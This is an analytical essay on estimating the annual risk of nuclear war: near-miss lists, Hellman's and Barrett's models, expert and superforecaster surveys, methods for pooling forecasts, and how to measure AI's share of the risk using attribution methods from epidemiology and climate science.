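On 25 January 1995, Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not launch. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false alarm led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Analysts disagree about how seriously Yeltsin considered one. Relations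 with the United States were good, which gave him a strong reason to doubt the warning.

### Counting near misses

The best-known list of near misses is in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House. According to the Taipei Times (2014), it contains 13 instances since 1962 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons, several of them after technical malfunctions or breakdowns in communication. The 1962 start date excludes a 1960 alarm in which an American warning system mistook the rising moon for Soviet missiles with "99.9% certainty", and a 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina in which one hydrogen bomb completed three of its four arming steps.

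What counts as a near miss is a matter of judgement, and other lists differ. Lewis and Aghlani later gave 12 cases, while Rethink Priorities counts 18 close calls from accidents alone in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018).

A longer list of near misses does not necessarily raise the estimate, just as counting more crises barely changed the annual rate. There were 13 near misses in the 52 years to 2014, or one every four years. None ended in nuclear use, so by Laplace's rule the chance of use per near miss is 1/15, and the annual rate is 0.25 × 1/15, or 1.7%. If historians found another 13 cases in the same period, the rate would be 0.5 × 1/28, or 1.8%. Near misses add information only when the analyst has other evidence about how close they came to nuclear use.

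This affects how much secrecy matters. In *Too Close for Comfort*, an article about the report he co-wrote, Sasan Aghlani expects that other cases remain unknown outside government, because nuclear states want to protect their launch policies and avoid embarrassment. The Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba stayed secret until 1992. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk. It would give a lower bound on the number of close calls, but estimating the risk also requires knowing the chance that a close call ends in use. If that chance were known to be 1%, doubling the 13 cases would double the estimate from 0.25% to 0.5% a year.

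Published lists of near misses also favour older and more dramatic cases. Recent incidents may still be classified, and alarms that operators explain within minutes are rarely publicised.

### Hellman's estimate for a Cuban-type crisis

Hellman's model, which he first published in 2008, considers only nuclear wars that start with a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three events in 50 years | 6% a year |
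| A major crisis follows | One of the three events | 1/3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Judgement | 10–50% |
| The war becomes full-scale | Judgement | 10–50% |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Multiplying 6% by a third gives a 2% annual chance of a crisis. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.2% to 1% a year, and the chance of a full-scale war is 0.02% to 0.5%.

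The number of potential triggers Hellman counts has no effect on his result. Three triggers in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis per three triggers, gives one crisis in 50 years, and ten triggers would have given the same rate. His estimate of nuclear use therefore rests on a single crisis and a judgement about how likely it was to turn nuclear.

The participants disagreed widely about that likelihood. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1%, and his treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounts Bundy's and Dillon's views because they did not know about the torpedoes and gave too little thought to the battlefield weapons. That is a good reason to use a higher figure than Bundy's, but it doesn't establish how much higher. With Bundy's 1%,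 the annual rate of nuclear use would be 0.02%, a fiftieth of Hellman's upper figure.

Hellman has also suggested that there was around a 25% chance the submarine captain would have fired, reasoning that one of the two officers involved wanted to. This figure is more an expression of uncertainty than a measurement. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk of deterrence failing from all causes on the order of 1% a year. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like 1962 becomes a full-scale nuclear war above 10%, while his original ranges imply a chance of 1% to 25%.

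He calls the Cuban estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every other place where a crisis could start. But the 1962 crisis is arguably the only one that severe the world has had, so one in 50 years may already be close to the worldwide rate.

### A model of launch on a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues modelled a narrower event, in which the United States or Russia launches nuclear weapons in response to a false warning of attack by the other. They gave each input a range instead of a single value, drew 10,000 random combinations of values and calculated the annual risk for each. The main inputs were as follows.

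| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | Hellman |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Missile Display Conferences | 43–255 a year | American data, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None or two a year | American data, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain an alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier studies |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | 0–100%, weighted towards low values | One case, Russia in 1995 |
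| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | 0–100%, all equally likely | No cases |

The model treats Russian procedures and alarm rates as equivalent to American ones. In calm times, a false alarm has to pass through all the stages described above. In a crisis, an alarm that operators simply fail to explain in time can also reach a leader. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unexplained when time runs out is

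P(unexplained) = e^(−w/y).

With y at 3.5 minutes, the chance is about 1% for an apparent attack on Russia by land-based missiles, which leaves about 16 minutes in a crisis. It is close to 100% for an apparent attack from a submarine near the Russian coast, which leaves almost no time.

The median estimate was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, with a mean of 2% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, although the average inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis per year.

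A rough calculation with average values shows where the calm-time half comes from. Two countries with 0.86 Threat Assessment Conferences a year each would have had about 63 in the 37 years the model covers. Barrett and colleagues use the equivalent of Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened to estimate the chance that a given conference reaches a leader, which gives 1/65. Their distribution for the chance of a launch in calm times averages one third. The annual risk is then 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9%.

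As with the list of near misses, the number of alarms nearly cancels out of the risk estimate, unless it is zero. When Barrett and colleagues varied the alarm rates, they noticed that fewer false alarms reduced the estimated risk less than proportionately, because there was also less evidence that alarms seldom reach a leader.

Their sensitivity analysis shows that the estimated risk depends especially on decision times, the number of Threat Assessment Conferences, the type of missile indicated and the chance that a leader launches. The chance that a leader launches has the least evidence behind it. Its averages, a third in calm times and a half in a crisis, come almost entirely from the prior. Assuming instead that leaders would launch on only one such warning in a hundred would cut the calm-time risk by a factor of more than thirty.

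Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years without an inadvertent war, which rule out an annual risk above about 8% at the usual 95% level. They concede that this test is weak. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this agreement lends little support to their estimate, because Hellman's figure covers every cause of a US-Russian nuclear war while theirs covers only inadvertent war, and they took their crisis rate from him.

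### Luck or working safeguards

Political scientist Scott Sagan documented false alarms and accidents in the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that complex organisations cannot eliminate such failures and that added safeguards can create new ones. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the Chatham House report, also attributes much of the success in avoiding nuclear use to luck. The report's summary concludes that the world has "been lucky". The report stresses that individuals sometimes prevented a launch by disobeying protocol.

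The French analyst Bruno Tertrais takes the opposite view, that the safeguards worked and the world was seldom close to nuclear war. Rethink Priorities finds weak support for this in the many accounts that end with staff concluding that the alarm was false because no other sensor showed an attack. On this view, Petrov was one of the safeguards, since the Soviet Union had assigned an officer to judge warnings.

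Both sides can accept the same list of incidents, but they disagree about the probability that a serious near miss ends in nuclear use. For the 13 Chatham House cases, different probabilities would imply the following.

| Chance that each near miss ends in use | Chance that none of the 13 did | Annual rate of use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.025% |

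The absence of nuclear use nearly rules out the first row. It favours the last row over the second by only about four to one, although their annual rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Distinguishing further between them requires examining which barriers remained in each near miss. The argument that safeguards would have prevented nuclear use is fairly strong for 1979, when staff could check the sensors and a president would still have had to decide. It is weaker for the submarine in 1962, where the remaining barrier was a few exhausted officers.

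The answer also depends on whether barriers fail independently. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred alarms would all fail together once in a million. But if one alarm in a thousand has a cause that defeats all three, the chance of total failure is about one in a thousand. A crisis can be such a cause, because it lowers the evidence required for high confidence in a warning, leaves less time to check it and makes leaders more willing to believe it. The submarine confrontation, the shooting down of a U-2 and another U-2's accidental flight into Soviet airspace all happened on 27 October 1962. Barrett and colleagues allow for some differences between crises and calm periods, but otherwise assume that their inputs are uncorrelated.

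### What the National Academies concluded

Hellman proposed that prestigious scientific bodies estimate the failure rate of deterrence. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, this eventually led to the National Academies' study. The study committee did not produce such an estimate, and its 2023 report leaves open whether the overall risk is rising or falling.

The National Academies committee was wary of overall risk figures but thought quantitative analysis could still expose assumptions, describe uncertainty and identify what further evidence would help. It asked analysts to state their assumptions, show how these affect the result, and recognise the biases of the experts they rely on. It also noted that relative risks may be easier to communicate to decision makers than absolute ones.

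Comparing a model's estimates can be more useful than relying on its overall figures, because a large error in an input the estimates share may not change the comparison. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide. Halving the chance of a launch throughout the model would halve both figures, but the risk would still fall by two thirds.

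Such an estimate can still be wrong if the change affects more than one branch of the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that if a country believed its rival's submarines were staying far away, the rival might exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack. Their estimate of the benefit of keeping submarines away leaves out this added risk of deliberate use.

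## Adjusting the baseline to present conditions

The historical record and the accident models both average over decades in which most of the nuclear danger came from the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. No formula gives the effect of a treaty's expiry or a border war on the annual rate, so analysts who want a current figure rely mostly on judgement, collected through surveys and forecasts.

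### Conditions since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, most directly raises the risk of deliberate use, because Russia might use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat. In November 2024 Russia revised its published doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. The war could also cause inadvertent escalation. Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia could mistake an attack on a radar that watches for American missiles for the start of a much larger attack.

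On 7 May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. Both have nuclear weapons, so if one used them, the other could quickly respond in kind. Missiles cross the border within minutes, and radar operators cannot tell whether a missile is carrying a nuclear warhead. Such fighting therefore raises the risk of inadvertent as well as deliberate nuclear use.

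Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with, and the strikes matter mainly for how many states will have nuclear weapons in ten or twenty years. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025 (Aylward, Engelke et al., *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). Of these, 85% expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, and two thirds of that group named Iran.

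New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) warned that its end would leave no arms reduction treaty between the two largest nuclear powers. Extra warheads do not give anyone a new reason to start a nuclear war, so the loss of limits probably matters more for the size of a war, and for the risk of inadvertent use if planners who know less about the other side assume the worst.

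China's build-up could raise or lower the risk of nuclear use. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in mid-2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The department also believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which would raise the risk of inadvertent use. But a larger force is harder to destroy in a first strike, so Beijing would be under less pressure to use it early in a war over Taiwan.

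Informed people disagree even about whether the total risk has risen or fallen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (2025) describes the risk of nuclear use as higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. But the share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who predicted no nuclear use within ten years rose from 52% to 78% in one year.

### The 2024 survey

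The most careful attempt to get numbers from specialists is the survey by Williams and colleagues, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. The researchers first held interviews to find the questions on which experts disagree, then emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience (five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree), and 110 completed the first questionnaire between March and May 2024. Another 41 superforecasters also completed it. A second questionnaire, on policies, followed from June to August. Participants explained their forecasts in writing and reported spending a median of nine hours on the two questionnaires.

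The median probability given for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, but answers varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. As annual rates, the experts' quartiles are about 0.05% and 1%, which differ by a factor of twenty, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about five. In a separate sample of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10%.

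When asked where a catastrophe would most likely start, participants spread the probability across several regions. Experts who had not chosen a given region as their speciality gave median estimates of 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. Israel and Iran were a fifth option. Specialists tended to give their own region a higher probability, but the difference was statistically significant only for Korea (28% against 20%). Because the risk is spread this widely, even a lasting peace in Ukraine would remove only a modest part of it.

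Williams and colleagues also asked how likely certain events were to happen by 2030, and by what factor each would change the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the US fight, over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
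| Russia and another NATO member fight, same threshold | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| China and the US fight, same threshold | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| North and South Korea fight, same threshold | 8% | 1.6 | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| India and Pakistan fight, same threshold | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

The survey's term for these multipliers is "relative risk", but they compare the risk given the event with the forecaster's overall risk, which already allows for the chance of the event. A comparison with the event's absence gives a larger number. If the event has probability e and multiplier m, then

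risk without the event = overall risk × (1 − em) ÷ (1 − e).

For an invasion of Taiwan, e is 0.25 and m is 2.3, so the risk without an invasion is 0.57 times the overall risk. An expert who held exactly these views would raise a 5% forecast to 11.5% on learning that China was going to invade, and cut it to 2.8% on learning that it was not. The risk with an invasion is therefore about 4 times the risk without one. Experts thought a war between Russia and the United States much less likely, so the same ratio for that war is 3.5, only slightly higher than its m of 3.1.

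Even the corrected figure does not isolate the risk that an invasion would cause, because people who learned of one might also raise their forecasts after concluding that Beijing was more reckless, or deterrence weaker, than they had thought. Williams and colleagues therefore told participants to count only causal effects in the second questionnaire, which included a policy on AI in nuclear command.

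The forecasts date from spring 2024 and cannot be updated automatically from the events of 2025. The India-Pakistan fighting, for instance, reportedly killed well under 500 people, so it doesn't count as the conflict to which experts had given a 20% chance. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), the abstract of an article that Alexander Sorg presented in October 2025, gives the same medians, evidently from the same survey, so it doesn't provide a newer estimate.

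The answers about detonations are harder to reconcile with the headline figures. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation by 2030, 1.3% of an inadvertent one and 1% of an accidental one. Superforecasters gave 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding increase in the forecast of catastrophe (four, three and one for experts) and adding the results gives 9%, which is the largest share of the total risk that catastrophes before 2030 could contribute, since each would have to begin with a detonation. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the years to 2030 would contribute about 28%. Experts may have expected most of the danger to come after 2030. Their answers to the two sets of questions may also have been inconsistent, or it may not be valid to combine medians from different people in this way.

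### Other forecasts on the same scale

Experts have answered similar questions before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 2024 survey, asked specialists about nuclear war in 1988 and 1997. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed non-proliferation and security experts about a nuclear attack anywhere in the world. In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War.

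The more recent *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from Open Nuclear Network, considers only those two states and gives forecasts produced with the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. The table shows all of these estimates on one scale, using medians for figures from surveys.

| Source and respondents | Event | Horizon | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997: 11 experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
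| Lugar, 2005: 79 experts | A nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015: 50 experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022 tournament: 37 superforecasters | A weapon kills over 1,000 people | To 2030 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2022 tournament: 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | To 2030 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament: 88 superforecasters | Same | To 2030 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
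| 2024 survey: 110 experts | Nuclear catastrophe | To 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 survey: 41 superforecasters | Same | To 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 survey: experts | Deliberate detonation | To 2030 | 1% | 0.18% |
| 2024 survey: superforecasters | Same | To 2030 | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Open Nuclear Network and Swift Centre | US-China nuclear exchange | To 2030 | 1.3% | About 0.3% |
| Aylward and colleagues: 447 respondents | Any nuclear use | 10 years | 22% say yes | None |

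The PS21 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues report it differently in two places, as a median of 5% over 25 years in their text and as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. The 6.8% may be the mean of the same answers, in which case the 25-year horizon would apply to both. A 6.8% risk over 25 years would be an annual rate of 0.28%.

Several rows can serve as forecasts of hostile use, and they do not rise over time. The highest is from 2005, when fear of nuclear terrorism was widespread. For 2024, adding the experts' medians for deliberate and inadvertent detonation gives 2.3% by 2030, or about 0.4% a year, and the superforecasters' sum gives 0.1%. Sums of medians are rough, but both are below the 0.6% to 1.2% that the standard priors give from 81 years without use. So the forecasters who examined present conditions most closely put the risk below the long-run estimates, even during a war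 in Europe. Some of them explained that deterrence had held since 1945 and that leaders have strong reasons to avoid catastrophe. Their forecasts are hard to reconcile with NTI's claim that the danger is the greatest since 1962, unless the risk in most years since then was much smaller than the long-run estimates suggest.

The forecasts also conflict. One gives a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030, while experts in 2024 gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation by anyone, even though that forecast covers more countries and a longer period. The figures came from different panels answering different questions, and such gaps are a fair indication of how much the results depend on the wording and on who is asked.

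The US-China forecasts put the risk at 3.4% if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the region, 1.1% if it does not, and 1.3% overall. These figures are consistent if the chance d of a deployment satisfies 3.4d + 1.1(1 − d) = 1.3, which gives about 9%. Because the published figures are rounded, anything from roughly 4% to 13% would fit.

The last row has no annual rate because 22% is the proportion of respondents who predicted nuclear use, not an estimate of its probability. If every respondent thought the chance of nuclear use was 30%, all of them would reasonably predict that it won't happen, and the survey would record 0%, whereas if they all thought it was 55%, it would record 100%. A small shift in opinion around 50% can therefore change the published figure a lot, which may partly explain the sharp change since the year before. The respondents were also not a neutral sample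 of world opinion, since 231 of the 447 were American citizens, according to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026).

The Doomsday Clock is even less like a probability. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set it at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. The clock doesn't refer to a specific event or period, and it covers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear weapons. Its units have no fixed meaning. It stood at 17 minutes in 1991, twelve times further from midnight, but nobody claims that the danger has grown twelvefold. It stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis because the *Bulletin* did not reset it during those two weeks. The clock reflects how worried a group of scientists and policy specialists are, and an analyst should not use it in a calculation.

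### Forecasts about Ukraine in autumn 2022

In October 2022, as Russian forces retreated, forecasters gave unusually high probabilities of nuclear use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists several of these estimates.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Samotsvety | Russia detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 12 months | 16% |
| 13 October | Swift Centre | Hostile detonation in Europe | 6 months | 9% |
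| 26 October | Polymarket | Russia detonates a nuclear weapon | 2 months | 6% |
| 27 October | Hypermind | Hostile detonation | 2 months | 11% |
| 18 November | Good Judgment | Russia detonates a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 12 months | 5% |

Converting the two-month forecasts into annual rates gives 31% for Polymarket and 50% for Hypermind. Those rates are misleading because the traders presumably thought the coming weeks were unusually dangerous, not that the risk would stay that high all year. A forecast made during a crisis should apply only to the period it covers.

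Forecasts of a wider war varied more. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year at 1.6%, a tenth of its 16% for Russian use in Ukraine. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. Both Samotsvety's 16% and Tegmark's 17% could be right only if practically every Russian use grew into a global war. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022.

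The best-known number from that autumn is a conditional forecast. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine encircled the Russian forces at Kherson, a city in the south. This isn't a 50% forecast of nuclear use. The overall probability is

P(use) = P(encircled) × P(use, given encircled) + P(not encircled) × P(use, given not encircled).

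Suppose the chance of nuclear use without an encirclement was 1%. A 10% chance of an encirclement would then give an overall probability of 5.9%, and a 30% chance would give 15.7%. Two forecasters who both accepted the intelligence agencies' estimate could therefore have differed as much as Good Judgment and Samotsvety did, because they disagreed about the Ukrainian army's prospects. Russia withdrew from Kherson between 9 and 11 November, a week before Good Judgment's forecast. An encirclement was then no longer possible, so the overall probability in this example would have fallen to 1%.

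The 50% forecast also cannot be checked, because it applied only if Ukraine encircled the army, and the army withdrew. The forecast may even have helped to prevent nuclear use, since American officials warned Moscow of the consequences in those weeks.

The periods covered by the unconditional forecasts have ended without a nuclear detonation, but this barely helps to rank the forecasts. Good Judgment gave that outcome a probability of 95% and Samotsvety gave it 84%, so it favours Good Judgment by only 1.13 to 1. The Lugar survey is similarly hard to assess. Its ten-year period ended in 2015 without an attack, but that was the most likely outcome even if the median forecast of a 20% risk was right. The forecasts of its 79 experts don't count as 79 separate tests, because they all covered the same decade.

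### Calibration over long horizons

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. To show that 5% is too high by the usual statistical standard, a critic would need 59 independent forecasts of 5% in which the event never happened. For forecasts of 1%, the critic would need 299. In its 2025 study of nuclear forecasting, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likewise says that calibration would require many instances of nuclear use and near misses, while only a handful of crises have made use even remotely plausible. It adds that 1945 is a poor guide because Japan did not know the weapon existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use one.

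Superforecasters earned their name on other kinds of question. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for skilled forecasters concerns horizons of one to six months, and that the longer forecasts researchers have studied mostly involve subjects with plenty of data, such as economic growth. Scoring rules also offer little reward for precision near zero. Under the common Brier rule, the penalty for giving probability p to an event that does not happen is p². The penalty is therefore 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and 0.0025 for 5%, but 0.09 for a forecast of 30% on a single ordinary question. A person could build an excellent record without learning to tell 1% from 5%, the two figures the groups disagree over.

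Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers instead of the outcome, a method called reciprocal scoring. According to earlier work they cite, forecasts made this way can be as accurate as forecasts rewarded based on real outcomes. But when the whole profession might be wrong, correctly predicting its answer is weak evidence that a forecaster knows the truth. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as border clashes or an invasion, are easier to test because those events happen more often. Testing them does not check forecasts of the last steps, from war to nuclear use and from nuclear use to catastrophe.

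### Why experts and superforecasters differ fivefold

The survey's conditional answers show that the experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether a war would kill ten million people through nuclear weapons, and less about whether the war would happen. Multiplying each group's median by its multiplier for an invasion of Taiwan gives the chance of catastrophe if Taiwan were invaded, which is 11.5% for the experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters. This is a sixfold difference, though the groups nearly agreed on the chance of the invasion itself (25% and 19%). For a war between Russia and the United States, they differed by a factor of almost three on the chance of war and more than five on the chance of catastrophe given war.

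Yet the superforecasters and experts held similar general beliefs. Williams and colleagues asked participants to rank statements on the strength of deterrence, the likelihood of retaliation after a nuclear strike, disarmament, and the link between nuclear energy and proliferation, and found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. Their estimates may differ fivefold because they have different habits for turning beliefs into numbers. Superforecasters tend to begin with how often something has happened, and a catastrophe on this scale never has. Experts are more likely to think of particular ways a disaster could happen.

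Selection could also explain some of the gap. People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it and to spend nine hours on a survey about it. Selection also affects the superforecasters, because a tournament of short questions rewards people who expect little to change. Other skews in the sample have less obvious effects. Few experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and only 12 of the 110 chose China and the United States as their speciality. Only 11 superforecasters gave answers about Taiwan.

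Discussion does not seem to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal account of the 2022 tournament, reports that specialists and superforecasters barely persuaded each other in four months of debate, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours the superforecasters' estimates over the experts' for catastrophic risks in general. People with lower forecasts were better at predicting other people's answers, those with the highest forecasts showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and the evidence on track records did not favour experts. These are reasons to give the superforecasters more weight, but not to set the experts aside, because the first has the weakness of reciprocal scoring and the third rests on scant evidence, as the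 paper acknowledges. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty. A reasonable central range for the baseline risk of catastrophe is 0.05% to 0.25% a year, although a quarter of the experts gave forecasts equivalent to about 1% a year or more.

### Pooling the answers

A survey's headline number also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. For example, five invented forecasts of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 17%, most of which comes from the 60% forecast. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds (here, the fifth root of their product), and converts the result back into a probability, which gives 4.4%.

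The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the five is right but cannot tell which. The geometric mean of odds treats a change from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as one from 1% to 10%, but it gives great influence to answers extremely close to zero, and it fails if anyone answers zero, as two experts did in 2024. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Williams and colleagues chose it for that reason and because, in their earlier work, it had never produced the highest or lowest result of the methods they compared.

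Averaging the medians of the two groups from 2024 gives a risk of 3% by 2045, or 0.15% a year. Pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, or 0.11% a year. This estimate depends more on which group is asked than on how the answers are pooled.

The order of pooling and multiplying matters when an analyst combines two sets of expert answers. The median expert thought that a crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%. A quarter of the median forecast of 5% is 1.25 percentage points, but the median reduction implied by individual experts' answers was only 0.85 points. The two figures can differ because the expert with the median forecast is usually not the one with the median view of the policy. When individual answers are available, it is better to calculate the effect for each respondent before pooling.

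## Defining the world without AI and computing the share

Forecasts from 2024 already allow for AI, since the forecasters knew that armed forces were adopting it. To isolate AI's contribution, an analyst compares two risks of the same event over the same period. R1 is the risk in the actual world, and R0 is the risk in the world without AI. Three measures describe the difference:

- excess risk = R1 − R0
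- relative risk = R1 ÷ R0
- attributable share = (R1 − R0) ÷ R1, or equivalently 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

In the opening example, R1 is 0.5% a year and R0 is 0.4%, so the relative risk is 1.25 and the attributable share is 20%. The share depends only on the relative risk, so someone can estimate it without knowing whether the annual rate is 0.05% or 0.5%. The excess risk also depends on the annual rate. A 20% share means one extra nuclear attack per thousand years if R1 is 0.5%, and one per ten thousand years if R1 is 0.05%.

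The analyst also has to decide which of the two risks a baseline represents. A baseline from recent forecasts is closer to R1, and dividing it by the relative risk gives R0. A baseline from the historical record is closer to R0, because armed forces did not use machine learning for most of the years since 1945. Multiplying that baseline by the relative risk gives R1. With a baseline of 0.5% and a relative risk of 1.25, the excess risk is 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is R1 and 0.125 percentage points if it is R0.

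### Attribution in epidemiology, climate science and AI

These measures come from epidemiology. According to *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, Levin first proposed the idea in 1953 for studies of cancer. His formula allows for the fact that only part of a population is exposed to a hazard. If the exposed proportion is q and exposure multiplies the risk by RR, then

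attributable share = q(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + q(RR − 1)).

Suppose, for illustration, that leaders rely on AI in a quarter of the crises that could turn nuclear, that AI doubles the risk in those crises, and that all the crises would be equally dangerous without AI. AI's share of the total risk, calculated with Levin's formula, is then 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. Readers need to check how a source defines "attributable risk", because the term can mean either the difference between two risks or, as Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes, Levin's share.

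Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. They simulate the climate many times with and without human influence, and count how often the event occurs in each set of runs. If its probability is p1 with human influence and p0 without, the "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − p0/p1. *DADA* (2015), a paper on attributing weather events, cites a 2004 finding by Stott and colleagues that human influence very likely accounted for over half the risk of European summer temperatures more than 1.6°C above a reference level. A fraction over half means that p1 is more than twice p0.

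Nobody has a model of world politics that can be run with and without AI, but a rule from climate science still applies. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, argue that to find the effect of carbon dioxide, modellers need runs with every influence except carbon dioxide, not runs with carbon dioxide alone. The right comparison for AI is therefore the present world, with its wars and arsenals, minus AI, rather than a peaceful world with AI added.

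People who assess AI models use a related test, "marginal risk". For open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, the test measures how much releasing the model adds to a danger such as cyberattacks, compared with closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for applying it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specify the threat, estimate the existing risk, examine existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

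The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this test and notes that marginal risk can be an increase or a decrease. The test has proved harder to apply. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much risk open models add over closed ones as one of the field's uncertainties.

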